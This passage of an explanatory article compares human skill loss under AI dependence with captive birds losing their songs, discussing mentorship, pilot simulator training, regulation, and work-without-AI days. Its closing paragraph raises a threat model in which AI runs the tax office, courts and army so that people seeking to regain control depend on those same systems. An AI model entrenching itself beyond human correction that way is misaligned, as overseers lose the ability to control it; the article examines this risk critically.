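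Experienced teachers matter in both cases. Young honeyeaters learned the wild song only when they had a live adult to copy. In the imagined profession where newcomers stop learning a skill, a quarter of the members still have it after 30 years, but all of them are within ten years of retirement. *Mentorship, Interrupted*, which is about newcomers to open-source software in the Google Summer of Code programme, argues that generative AI makes mentors more important. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to offer personal mentoring on a scale that human teachers can't match, so it might also do some of the teaching.

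### Where the comparison fails

People keep records that can outlast every living expert. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make prehistoric kinds of stone tools by studying old ones and experimenting. Written instructions can't replace practice for a skill such as surgery, but they let people begin relearning a lost skill with far more knowledge than a captive bird has.

People can also decide to maintain a skill they rarely need. Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, although most will never face them in flight. Such training takes time and money, which a company may be unwilling to spend if its competitors don't. Regulators can require everyone to train, as they do for pilots, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies that profit from AI will have more money to lobby against such rules.

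Finally, people can change the system they depend on, which a zoo animal can't do. A school can replace an AI that gives answers with one that gives hints, and a hospital can reserve some days for work without AI. Detection fell at the Polish centres even though they already had such days, so that measure may not be enough. Changing a whole government would be much harder. If AI ran the tax office, the courts and the army, people who wanted to take back control might have to rely on the systems they were trying to replace.
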